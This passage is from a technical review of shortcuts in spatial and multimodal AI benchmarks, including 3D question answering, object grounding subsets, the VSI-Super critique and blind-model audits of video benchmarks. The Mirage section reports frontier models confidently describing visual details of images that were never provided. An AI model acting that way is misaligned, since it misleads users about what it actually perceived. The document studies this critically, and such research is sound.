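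### Text, images and point clouds of the same rooms

A fairer comparison would give each kind of model the same rooms. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with ScanNet's videos, and its revised version includes models from 2026. Image-based models received 64 frames from each video, and 3D-LLMs received the point cloud with its colours or with image features. Text-only models received a list of the objects with their categories, positions, sizes and appearance. All the scores use refined exact match.

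On ScanQA, 3D-LLMs averaged 33.8%, image-based models without task training 31.4% and text-only models 24.3%. On SQA3D, 3D-LLMs averaged 44.3% and text-only models 38.9%. Image-based models trained on 3D tasks scored highest on both benchmarks, beating the 3D-LLMs by roughly 8 points. The results mostly follow training, with point clouds beating text and images when only the 3D-LLMs had trained for the task, and losing when the image-based models had trained too. One of the top-scoring models, Video-3D LLM, also adds position information to its video features, so its success doesn't show that images are enough without geometry.

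Zhang and colleagues also tested trained 3D-LLMs with parts of the input removed. The table gives the models' ScanQA scores in per cent. It omits a fifth model, Chat-3D, which scored only 10% with its normal input.

| Model | Normal input | Coordinates removed | Colours or image features removed | All scene input removed | Written object list instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 34.5 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
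| Chat-Scene | 40.3 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| LEO | 46.8 | 23.4 | 33.7 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| LL3DA | 34.4 | 1.2 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 20.3 |

The first two models receive features from photographs of the room as well as its coordinates. Removing the coordinates barely affects them, but Chat-Scene loses nearly 15 points without its image features. This is fairly direct evidence that Chat-Scene answers ScanQA mainly from what objects look like. LEO and LL3DA, which work from coloured point clouds, depend much more on coordinates.

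LL3DA fell from 34.4% to 1.2% in one test but did equally well in another with its encoder's features set to zero, probably because the 3D input was removed at different stages, as with LEO's two blind scores on SQA3D. Li and colleagues appear to have trained each version separately, while Zhang and colleagues removed the coordinates from a model that was already trained. A score of 1.2% is far below what a blind guesser achieves, so the model was malfunctioning rather than guessing. LL3DA therefore responds strongly to the 3D input it was trained with, but could have learned to score as well without it.

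Removing the colours from LL3DA's point clouds lowered its ScanQA score by half a point, although ScanQA often asks what colour something is. The model was probably already answering many of those questions with typical colours. LEO, which represents each object by a single token, also kept most of its score when Zhang and colleagues masked the tokens of the objects that each question concerned. Its ScanQA score fell from 29.5% to 26.5%, a loss of about a tenth.

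Chat-Scene scored 55.5% with a written list of objects, 15 points above its normal score, so a description can replace a scan well on these questions. Geometry may still have helped, because the list included every object's position and size. The list also stated colours and categories directly, and the experiment did not isolate which of these details helped. The team built another benchmark, ScanReQA, that tests each spatial relation with four related questions.

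### Rules about position in the picture

If the questions don't require geometry, a rule much simpler than a neural network should be able to answer them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry*, tested this on the 3D part of CV-Bench, which has 600 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera and 600 about which is closer to a third object. For the camera questions, they always chose the object whose bounding box reached lower in the picture. This rule answered 85.3% correctly using only the bounding boxes.

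Several vision-language models did worse than the rule on the same questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.2%, BAGEL 81.5% and InternVL3.5-8B 83.2%. The team counts a model's answer as correct only if it holds when the two options swap places. This isn't unfair to the models, because the rule gives the same answer in either order.

The questions are also easy in another respect. Yang and colleagues measure difficulty by the relative gap

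g = |d₁ − d₂| / max(d₁, d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two distances that the question compares. If one object is 2 metres from the camera and the other 3, the gap is one third. No question in CV-Bench-3D has a gap below 0.16, and in almost 99% of the questions about distance to a third object the gap is at least 0.40. A very rough sense of depth is enough there, so a high score could come from the rule, from crude geometry or from both.

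The team built 3DCueBench to separate them. It has 800 two-option questions about single images from ten datasets, half on distance from the camera ("depth") and half on distance to a third object ("distance"). Depth questions are paired with a rule based on height in the picture, and distance questions with the rule that the object nearer in the flat picture is nearer in space. The rule gives the right answer in half the questions and the wrong answer in the other, "cue-conflicting" half, so always following it scores exactly 50%. Each half contains equally many questions at every difficulty level. The smallest gap is 0.10, because below that the answer often depends on whether one measures to an object's surface or its centre.

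| Model | Question type | Rule right (%) | Rule wrong (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Depth | 86.2 | 69.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Distance | 93.4 | 35.7 | 64.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Depth | 92.5 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | Distance | 92.0 | 37.0 | 64.5 |

Both models did worse than chance on cue-conflicting distance questions. Lack of ability alone would not produce this, so something biased them towards the wrong answer. To estimate how strong this bias was, suppose a model follows the rule on a share s of questions and judges the geometry correctly with probability p on the rest. It then scores s + (1 − s)p when the rule is right and (1 − s)p when the rule is wrong, so the difference between the two scores is s. For GPT-5.5, this gives an s of 58% for distance and 16% for depth, while p is about 84% for both. On this account, GPT-5.5 judges both kinds of question about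 equally well when it doesn't follow the rule, but it follows the rule much more often for distance.

The calculation assumes that cue-conflicting questions are no harder in other ways. The team paired the two halves by dataset and gap, which helps, but scenes where 2D distance misleads may also contain more overlapping objects or more unusual camera angles.

GeoUG, a specialised system from the same team, does far better. It drafts an answer and then decides whether to check it. To check, it generates a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to every point in the image, then places the objects in 3D and takes measurements. It scored 90.8% on 3DCueBench, even though an answer counted only if it was correct in both option orders, which the scoring in the table does not require. Without generating depth maps, the same model scored 75.4%.

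GeoUG's last training stage helped it on questions comparing distances between objects, because the only examples it used for them were ones in which flat distance points to the wrong answer. But learning to contradict the rule could not by itself have produced a 90% score, because on a balanced test contradicting it also earns 50%. DA3, a depth estimator with no language model, scored 90.9% when the team applied the same measuring procedure to its depth maps. A single picture therefore contains enough geometry to answer about nine in ten of these questions, and vision-language models that get them wrong are failing to extract or use it.

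The questions in 3DCueBench give each object's position as coordinates, so a model can apply the flat-distance rule without an image. Yang and colleagues found that two blind models' answers to the distance questions matched the rule 99.6% and 100% of the time. Because of the balancing, the rule did not help them, and their accuracy was between 48.9% and 50.4%. A classifier trained on the numbers in the questions did slightly better, with 56.1% on depth and 53.5% on distance, so a small text-only pattern remains.

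### Matching frames instead of mapping rooms

Long videos seem to prevent shortcuts based on a single picture, since no one picture contains the answer. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced VSI-Super to test what they call spatial supersensing, the ability to build and update an internal model of the 3D world from continuous video. They said that their own work had not achieved this, but argued that a model cannot succeed on the benchmark merely by taking in more frames.

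VSI-Super has two parts. For the recall test, VSR, annotators used an image editor to insert an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames of a video tour of a home. They joined this video to other tours to make recordings of 10 minutes to 4 hours. The model has to say in what order the object appeared in four places, for example on the bed, in the bathtub, by the sink and on the floor. For the counting test, VSC, they joined several room tours and asked for the total number of objects of one kind.

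Within weeks, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, had nearly solved the recall test with a method they named NoSense. It uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and works as follows:

1. Take one frame per second and score each frame separately against the name of the inserted object.
2. Keep the four frames with the highest scores, in the order in which they occurred.
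3. Score each of these frames against each of the four places, for example "teddy bear" with "bathtub".
4. For each of the four answer options, add up the scores that pair the first frame with the first place, the second with the second, and so on. Choose the option with the highest total.

NoSense got 98.3% right on 10-minute videos and about 95% on those of 2 and 4 hours. Cambrian-S, the model that accompanied the benchmark, scored 45.0% at 10 minutes and 40.0% at an hour. When the team gave SigLIP the raw question instead of the object's name, NoSense still scored 90.0% and 75.0% at those lengths, so the result doesn't depend on careful prompting. The method uses time, since it keeps the frames in order, but it doesn't map any room or track objects between frames. A model can therefore solve VSR by recognising four unusual pictures.

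For the counting test, Udandarao and colleagues looked for a rule inside the Cambrian-S system itself. The system predicts the next frame, treats a large prediction error as a sign that the camera has entered a new place, counts the objects in each stretch separately and combines the counts. This works if the video never returns to a room, which is true of VSC. They played each 10-minute video several times in a row, which leaves the number of distinct objects unchanged. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 3.6% with two repeats and to zero with five, while the predicted counts grew in step with the number of repeats. Length alone does not explain the fall, because the system did not collapse in this way on ordinary VSC videos of the same duration. The scoring rule makes the fall look abrupt, since an estimate that is off by half or more earns nothing, but the system still counts the same objects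 again on each visit and so does not keep track of the room.

The Cambrian-S team replied on 20 November 2025, and the critics printed the reply in full. The team called the critics' experiments sound and accepted the counting failure as a limitation of the model. They had left out repeated scenes on purpose, because including them makes a general solution much harder to find, but now thought the next version should probably have them. They disagreed about the recall test, VSR, which they compared with testing a language model's memory by hiding a sentence in a long document. They argued that such a test isn't useless for language models just because a search command can find the sentence at once. They had also meant the question to come only after the video, as when people remember where they left something, and conceded that their paper had not made this clear.

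NoSense does break that condition, because it uses the question while processing the video. But enforcing the condition would probably not fix the test. A matcher could store SigLIP's embedding of every frame and search the embeddings once the question arrives. Four hours of video at one frame per second produces 14,400 embeddings, which take up a few tens of megabytes. To rule this out, the benchmark would also need a tight memory limit. The reply is more convincing about how to use VSR than about what it measures. A general model that passes under the intended conditions has shown that it remembers odd images well, which is worth knowing, but it may not have understood the space.

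In *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, a different team (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) criticises VSI-Super for its edited frames, spliced clips and focus on homes. They built a successor, VSI-Super-Wild, with 6,980 questions on 442 unedited videos of shops, streets, stations and other places, some more than four hours long. The questions cover which way the camera was moving at a given moment, the order in which places appeared, when objects first or last came into view, and how many distinct objects of a kind there were. To counter frame matching in the questions about places, the team took query frames from panoramic recordings and rotated them so that they show each place from a different direction than the video does.

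Scores are low, with Gemini-3.1-Pro leading at 44.36, followed by GPT-5.4 at 34.52 and Cambrian-S-7B at 34.22. Some of the difficulty may come from the test set-up rather than from spatial reasoning. Most models received 128 frames per video, or one every 18 seconds for a video of average length and one every two minutes for the longest, so an object that was briefly in view may not appear in any of the frames.

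Low scores from large models are also poor evidence that shortcuts are gone, since VSR looked hard until someone tried a simple method on it. The rotated frames protect only the 1,302 questions about the order of places. Another 3,350 questions, nearly half the benchmark, are about the order in which objects first or last appeared. A frame matcher could attempt those by searching for each object's name and noting the earliest or latest good match. Real objects that recur throughout a video are harder to locate this way than a teddy bear in a bathtub, so the method should do worse than it did on VSR.

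## Finding objects from their name and looks alone

NoSense found a teddy bear in hours of video by matching frames to its name. A model can also find the objects in many 3D grounding descriptions from their name or looks alone. It can find "the refrigerator left of the sink" from the noun if the room has only one refrigerator. When a room has several objects of the same kind, their looks can be enough. One ScanRefer description mentions a short trash can in front of a taller one, so a model can compare their heights without working out what "in front of" means. Finding the right object in such cases is weak evidence of spatial understanding. ScanRefer and Nr3D both include subsets that help show how much these cases contribute to a score.

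### One of a kind or one of several

ScanRefer's validation set has 1,875 "unique" descriptions, whose target is the only object of its class in the room, and 7,663 "multiple" ones, whose target shares the room with others of its class. If u is the share of unique descriptions, the overall score is

overall = u × (unique score) + (1 − u) × (multiple score).

Chen and colleagues used a baseline that picks at random among the true boxes of the right category. It scores 100% on unique descriptions and 18.1% on multiple ones. Their model, also given the true boxes, scored 74.1% and 32.6%. Weighted by subset size, the model scores about 41% overall and the baseline 34%. (The paper prints 30.0% for the baseline, which does not match its own subset sizes.) The model leads by 6 or 7 points overall because its 14-point lead on multiple descriptions outweighs its 26-point deficit on unique ones.

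Two systems from 2026 do much better on multiple descriptions. *Multiple Consistent 2D-3D Mappings for Robust Zero-Shot 3D Visual Grounding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCM-VG, which shows an off-the-shelf vision-language model photographs of each candidate object next to an overhead map. *Where to Look Matters* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IVSGround, which trains a small model to choose the most useful photographs and leaves the final decision to an off-the-shelf model. The table gives the percentage of predicted boxes that pass the 0.25 overlap threshold. The last column is calculated from the other scores using the formula above.

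| System | Unique | Multiple | Overall | Share of unique descriptions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' full model | 76.3 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 19% |
| IVSGround | 74.5 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 19% |
| MCM-VG | 81.8 | 54.9 | 62.0 | 26% |

The table's figures for both 2026 systems come from samples of only 250 descriptions. The scores imply that about 47 of IVSGround's descriptions were unique, compared with 66 of MCM-VG's. With IVSGround's mix, MCM-VG would have scored about 60%, so half of its four-point lead comes from an easier sample. Most of the rest comes from its higher score on unique descriptions. On multiple descriptions the two systems differ by less than a point, which is far too little to be meaningful with about 200 cases each. In a test not limited to such a sample, IVSGround scored lower, with 71.6% on unique descriptions and 46.1% on multiple ones.

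The subsets also show real progress. Since the first ScanRefer model, the score on "multiple" descriptions has risen by about 22 points in the small samples and by about 13 in IVSGround's other test. Better category recognition cannot explain most of this gain, because guessing with the correct category and true boxes scores only 18%. The newer systems must be using something else in the description, possibly the object's position or its looks.

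Evidence from earlier models suggests that looks help mainly with recognising what an object is. When Chen and colleagues added image features to a coordinates-only version of their model, its score rose from 64.3% to 76.0% on unique descriptions but only from 30.8% to 34.1% on multiple ones. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SeCG*, found a similar pattern with a different model on ScanRefer's hidden test set, where image features raised the unique score from 72.9% to 78.0% but slightly lowered the multiple score, from 37.0% to 36.4%. They suspect that appearance information makes the model rely less on relations between objects. Both models are much weaker than current vision-language models, which may make better use of a phrase like "the brown one".

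### Why filtering by category helps

Many grounding systems begin by discarding objects of the wrong category. IVSGround does this in two steps:

1. A language model extracts the target's category from the description. The system compares this word with the label of every detected object and keeps those whose labels are similar enough in meaning.
2. A vision-language model looks at a photograph of each remaining object and confirms or rejects the category.

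Suppose a room holds one refrigerator and six chairs. If a description refers to the refrigerator, a perfect category filter leaves one candidate, so the system is right however it interprets the rest of the sentence. The same filter leaves six candidates when the description refers to a chair, and a random choice among them is right one time in six.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the high score of InstanceRefer, an older system, on unique descriptions mainly to its filter. In their comparison, it scored 77.5% on unique descriptions and 31.3% on multiple ones, while a version of Chen and colleagues' model without image features scored 67.6% and 32.1%. Filtering appears to add about ten points, but only where the noun is enough to identify the object. InstanceRefer also used a different object detector, which may explain part of the gain.

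Filters can still help on harder cases. Chiang and colleagues found that adding the second step on Nr3D raised accuracy by about two points on easy descriptions and four on hard ones, because it removed lookalikes such as cabinets labelled as shelves.

Poor detection could also lower the multiple score, since a model cannot choose a box that the detector never proposed. In *Language Conditioned Spatial Relation Reasoning for 3D Object Grounding*, the best available box passed the 0.25 threshold for 88.6% of unique descriptions and 78.8% of multiple ones. The paper's model, ViL3DRel, scored 81.6% and 40.3%. It therefore reached 92% of the possible score on unique descriptions but only 51% on multiple ones, so most of the gap between the subsets comes from choosing the wrong box. Detection still matters for the overall score, which rose from 47.9% to 59.8% when ViL3DRel received the true boxes.

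### Nr3D, where the noun is never enough

Every Nr3D target has at least one distractor of its own class, and at most six according to Xiao and colleagues. If "easy" means one or two distractors and "hard" means three to six, a model that knows only the target's category and guesses among the objects in it will get between 33% and 50% of easy cases right and between 14% and 25% of hard ones. These ranges are a fair baseline because Nr3D supplies the true boxes.

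A second pair of subsets separates view-dependent descriptions, such as "the door on the left when facing them", from those that hold from any position. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows come from a sample of 250 descriptions.

| System | Easy | Hard | View-dependent | View-independent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReferIt3D model | 43.6 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 37.1 | 35.6 |
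| IVSGround | 67.5 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| IVSGround, sample | 73.5 | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 |
| IVSGround, sample, with true labels | 91.2 | 67.5 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 80.4 |

The original model did little better than guessing from the category alone. IVSGround more than doubled its score on hard descriptions, so it must be using more than the noun. The overall average would barely show a weakness with viewpoints, because only about a third of the descriptions depend on the viewpoint. IVSGround could fail all of those and still score 43%, well above the original model.

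True labels tell the system what each box contains, which makes category filtering perfect. On the sample, true labels removed two thirds of IVSGround's errors on easy descriptions but only a quarter on hard ones. Jin, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *SPAZER* that true labels also raised their system's score on Nr3D from 63.8% to 73.2%. Many of the errors on Nr3D are thus failures to recognise objects, which have little to do with space. Comparing a system that receives labels with one that doesn't would make the first look far better at spatial reasoning than it is.

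Sr3D's template sentences omit colour and shape, so scores on them give clearer evidence of whether a model uses position. The original ReferIt3D model scored 40.8% on Sr3D, while ViL3DRel scored 72.8% overall and 67.9% on hard cases. A model cannot reach that level from the nouns alone, so ViL3DRel almost certainly uses objects' positions, at least for short template sentences.

### Removing spatial relations from the model

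The ViL3DRel team also tested how much the model's spatial features contribute on Nr3D. For each pair of objects, ViL3DRel computes the distance between their centres and the horizontal and vertical angles of the line joining them. The team trained versions without some or all of these features, using true labels so that recognition errors would not affect the results.

| Features for pairs of objects | View-dependent (%) | View-independent (%) | Overall (%) |
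|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| Distance only | 53.8 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Angles only | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Distance and angles | 71.3 | 75.9 | 74.4 |

Adding distance alone raised the overall score by 3.6 points but lowered the view-dependent score by 4.5. The version without pairwise features still scored 62.4%, but it is not a test of names and looks alone, because it also received each object's position and size in the room and could have inferred some relations from them.

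As expected, the full set of features helped most on sentences that mention only distances, where it added 14 points, and those that mention only directions, where it added 13. But it also added about 9 points on sentences with no spatial description, so part of the improvement has another cause. Speakers may tend to single out objects in certain places even when they don't mention the place.

### Changing the description

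A model may use the spatial part of a description even when the noun would be enough, and the subsets can't show whether it does. Researchers can test this by altering the words and checking whether the model's choice changes. The most direct experiments come from 2D grounding, where a model finds an object in a photograph.

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) altered every description in the training and test sets of a photograph benchmark, then retrained two systems that had been designed to model relations between objects.

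| What the systems received | First system (%) | Second system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Words in random order | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Nouns only | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Adjectives only | 58.5 | 53.3 |

Removing verbs and prepositions lowered the first system's score by less than two points, so it hardly needed them. But some spatial information remains after they are removed. "The table next to the window" becomes "table window", which still suggests a table near a window, and adjectives such as "closest" stay in. Retraining also lets the systems adapt. Like blind fine-tuning, it measures how far a model can get with the remaining information, and is weaker evidence of how the original model worked.

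Cirik and colleagues then removed the descriptions. Trained on images alone, the first system picked the right object 41.1% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing, and the target was among its top two choices 73.1% of the time. The benchmark's designers had selected only objects with others of the same type in the picture, so a model could rule out a lone backpack without reading anything. Nr3D has a similar selection rule, so it may contain the same shortcut for any model that recognises the objects in the room.

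Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, showed people descriptions from the same benchmark with the words shuffled. At least three of five workers chose the right object for 83.7% of the descriptions. The share that would identify the object without their spatial part is probably lower, because people can often reconstruct the original sentence from its shuffled words.

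The team then had workers rewrite the remaining 16.3% so that mostly the same words pointed to a different object. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". A model that ignored word order would tend to choose the same object both times, so its accuracies on the two versions could add up to only about 100%. ViLBERT, the best model of the time, scored 72.0% on the originals and 70.9% on the rewrites, so it must have used word order fairly often. GroundNet, which was designed around sentence structure, scored 54.5% and 42.9%, which a model that ignored order could match. In a separate check, people found 95% and 96% of the targets.

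The 3D experiments mostly change the wording in other ways. *Can 3D Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Natural Language?* (2024) rewrites sentences in different styles while keeping their meaning, and finds that existing 3D models do markedly worse on the new versions. *ViGiL3D* (2025) provides descriptions with more varied language, and current grounding models score lower on them than on older benchmarks.

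Models that fail after a change of style are probably relying on familiar phrasing, which may include familiar ways of expressing spatial relations. This would be a different weakness from the one that shuffling reveals, because a model that used only the noun and the colour would be barely affected by a change of style that kept both. To test for the noun shortcut directly, researchers could delete the spatial part of each ScanRefer description and retrain, as Cirik and colleagues did in 2D. They could also swap "left" for "right" and check whether the model picks a different chair.

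### How often people find the object

All these tests assume that the full description identifies its target, but in ScanRefer it often doesn't. Huang and colleagues, who later built the linked grounding and question tests of Beacon3D, asked people to find the targets of 100 descriptions from the validation set. The participants found 69. Some descriptions used "left" or "right" without saying where the observer stood, some fitted several objects, and others were tedious to follow or belonged to a different object. After the team rewrote the texts, people found all 100 targets, and PQ3D, a leading 3D model, improved from 63% to 70%.

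A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model misunderstood the text, because a model can understand a description perfectly and still pick the wrong chair if the description fits two equally well. The problem is probably worst among multiple descriptions, since an unclear location doesn't matter when the room has only one refrigerator. If the sample had ScanRefer's usual mix and all 31 failures were on multiple descriptions, people would have found only about 61% of those targets. The 54% to 55% that the 2026 systems scored on multiple descriptions in their samples of 250 would then be close to what people manage with the original wording.

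But unclear wording explains only a small part of PQ3D's errors. It missed 37 targets before the rewriting and 30 after, and with only 100 descriptions, some of that change could be chance. The unclear wording also hid most of the gap between PQ3D and people, which was 6 points on the original texts and 30 points on the clear ones.

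## Audits of image and video benchmarks

Models can also answer many questions about photographs and videos without seeing them. Researchers have audited these benchmarks on a much larger scale than the 3D ones, in one case testing 115 video benchmarks by the same rules. Blind scores in these audits are mostly well above chance. Estimates of how much of a benchmark is open to shortcuts vary, largely because researchers count different things.

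Researchers first noticed the problem in benchmarks that use photographs. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on VQA, an early benchmark of questions about images, could answer correctly from the question alone, according to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Buch and colleagues answered many video questions from one selected frame. In 2024, MMStar's developers examined six image benchmarks and removed questions that models could answer without the image or that might have been in their training data, according to *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

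### What frontier models score without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the questions from six benchmarks, with all images and video frames removed. Three benchmarks cover medicine and microscopy, and the other three cover academic subjects and general video. The prompts still referred to an image and included no notice that it was missing.

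Models often answer questions about a missing image as if it were present. On a separate set of 200 such questions, the models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

Without images, the four models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

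The team also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This blind fine-tuning shows how predictable ReXVQA's answers are to a model that has learned the benchmark's patterns. It is much weaker evidence that the frontier models can't read X-rays, because neither they nor the radiologists had the same practice on ReXVQA questions. Training a similar model on the same questions with the X-rays included would show how much the images add.

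### Subtracting chance

The ratio in *Mirage* overstates how much the text reveals, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 40% without images and 60% with them on questions with four options. The ratio is 67%, but random guessing alone would score 25%. A fairer measure compares the two scores after subtracting chance:

corrected share = (blind score − chance) / (full score − chance).

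Here the ratio is 15/35, or 43%. To see why this is reasonable, suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k) × chance. With chance at 25%, a score of 40% means k is 20%, and a score of 60% means k is about 47%. The text alone is therefore enough for 43% of the questions the model can answer without guessing.

Correcting for chance matters most when there are few answer options. VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark in *Mirage*, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%, would have a ratio of 71% even though it got no help from the text.

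Asadi and colleagues report how many blind answers were correct for three models on three benchmarks. The table applies the correction to these figures, assuming five options per question on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four on MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Ratio (%) | Corrected share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
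| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

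Without images, the average score falls from 63% to 47%, which is still high for benchmarks meant to test vision. Scores without images vary widely between models. Gemini-3-Pro has the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them.

*Mirage* also states that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images in every case. The counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro, for which images add 37 points to a blind score of 32% on MicroVQA and 40 points to a blind score of 38% on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a separate run.

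### Telling the model that the image is missing

Blind scores also depend on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a note telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the original prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2, a split that is unlikely to arise by chance.

The team argues that a model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes an image is present, but reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess. They also found that merely naming the dataset in the prompt raised scores, which suggests that models retained something about these benchmarks from training. But they compared the two prompts on only one model, GPT-5.1, and with one wording of the note. The note may have made the model less likely to give a definite answer.

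A researcher who tells a model to guess may underestimate what it can do without the image. This affects the largest audit of video benchmarks, in which Song and colleagues told their blind models that they could not see the video and should guess.

### Five levels of attack

Videos allow more shortcuts than photographs. A model may answer from the text, from a single frame, or from many frames while ignoring their order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) sorts questions into those that a language model can answer from the text alone, those that need static images, and those that need the sequence of events.

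Song and colleagues turn this idea into a series of tests with what they call attackers. An attacker is a model or simple rule that receives only part of the input. They define a benchmark's exploitability as the largest margin over chance that any attacker in a given set achieves:

ε = max acc(a) − c,

where acc(a) is the accuracy of attacker a and c is chance. They compare this with a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which sees 32 frames of each video. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker comes within 5 points of the reference model's accuracy. Each level keeps the attackers from the levels before it.

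The team found 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and audited 115 of them, all in English, multiple-choice and answerable without sound. They took up to 300 questions from each. In the table, the count for the order level is the total minus the other counts.

| Level | What the new attackers receive | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options without the question | 17 |
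| Text | The question and options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 frames in random order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

Attackers can break 35 benchmarks without seeing any images or video. Two of these attackers use only the answer options. One always picks the most frequent answer position, and the other is Claude Opus 5, which reads the options without the question. On ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on people's physical skills, Claude picked the right option for 240 of 300 questions. In one of them, the wording sets the correct option apart. It says "participant" and gives no reason for the advice, while the other four options begin with "The player should" and give a reason.

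At the text level, general knowledge starts to help. One question in MMR-V asks for a suitable title for a video and offers eleven options. Ten are generic phrases about ratings, technology or the workplace, and the other names an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Both blind models correctly chose the episode title.

The pool level tests for repetition. One attacker copies the answer to an earlier question with nearly identical wording. A second gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers. A third trains a classifier on the benchmark's own text, as Brown and colleagues do in their stress test. TimeScope, for example, asks what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, and it repeats this question for two videos, one an hour long and the other three minutes. The six options and the answer are the same both times.

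In 63 of the benchmarks, at least half the questions are near-duplicates of others. Repeated wording makes it easier for a model to learn which answers are typical. It isn't always a flaw, though, because a question like "How many chairs are in the room?" can have a different answer for each room.

### Weak reference models and the 5-point margin

A benchmark can break either because its attackers do well or because the reference model does badly. If the reference model scores within 5 points of chance, the benchmark breaks at the option level even if the options reveal nothing, because always picking the most frequent answer position already scores about chance.

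LongTimeScope, which tests very long videos, appears to be such a case. Chance is 17%, and *Video-Index* reports scores of 15.7% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. Claude Opus 5 scored 40% with 512 frames, so the videos contain useful evidence that sparse sampling misses. With 40% as the reference, an attacker would need 35% to break the benchmark. The score with a single frame was 36.3%, so LongTimeScope might still break, but at a later level and with stronger evidence of a shortcut.

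VSI-Super-Wild, the successor to VSI-Super, shows a milder form of the problem. Chance is 25% and the 32-frame score is 32.5%, so an attacker needs only 27.5% to break the benchmark. A blind model, which sees no frames, reached about 29%. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 44.36 in the benchmark's own evaluation. With that score as the reference, an attacker would need about 39%, which is more than either the blind model's score or the 31.4% reached with a single frame. The two tests differ in their set-up, but a blind score 4 points above chance suggests only a minor shortcut.

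The 5-point margin roughly matches the sampling error of a score on 300 questions, and some close results depend on it. On two long-video benchmarks, MLVU and LongVideoBench, blind scores are 7.6 and 7.7 points below the 32-frame scores, so both pass the text level. Both would fail with the 8-point margin that Song and colleagues also try. The rule is also slightly biased towards finding a break, because it uses the best of several noisy attackers.

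In other ways, the audit may understate how exploitable the benchmarks are. The attackers were told to guess, which may have lowered their scores, and stronger attackers could break more benchmarks, so the team describes its exploitability figures as lower bounds. The audit also leaves out open-ended questions like those in ScanQA and SQA3D, so its counts don't directly measure how exploitable such questions are.

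### Are newer benchmarks easier to guess?

Song and colleagues report that 5 of 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) break before any visual input is given, compared with 30 of 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). The older group is small, and if age made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in six.

The rise is more convincing at the text and pool levels, where 17 of the 18 breaks are recent. A weak reference model doesn't explain most of the recent text-level breaks, because the reference usually scored far above chance in those cases. At the option level, similar shares of old and new benchmarks break, and weak references matter most.

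The team suspects that designers now rely more on language models to write questions and answers, which can make the answer possible to infer from the text alone. Consistent with this, blind models tended to score further above chance on benchmarks whose text was more predictable to a language model (rank correlation of magnitude 0.38). The text could also be predictable because the questions had leaked into training data.

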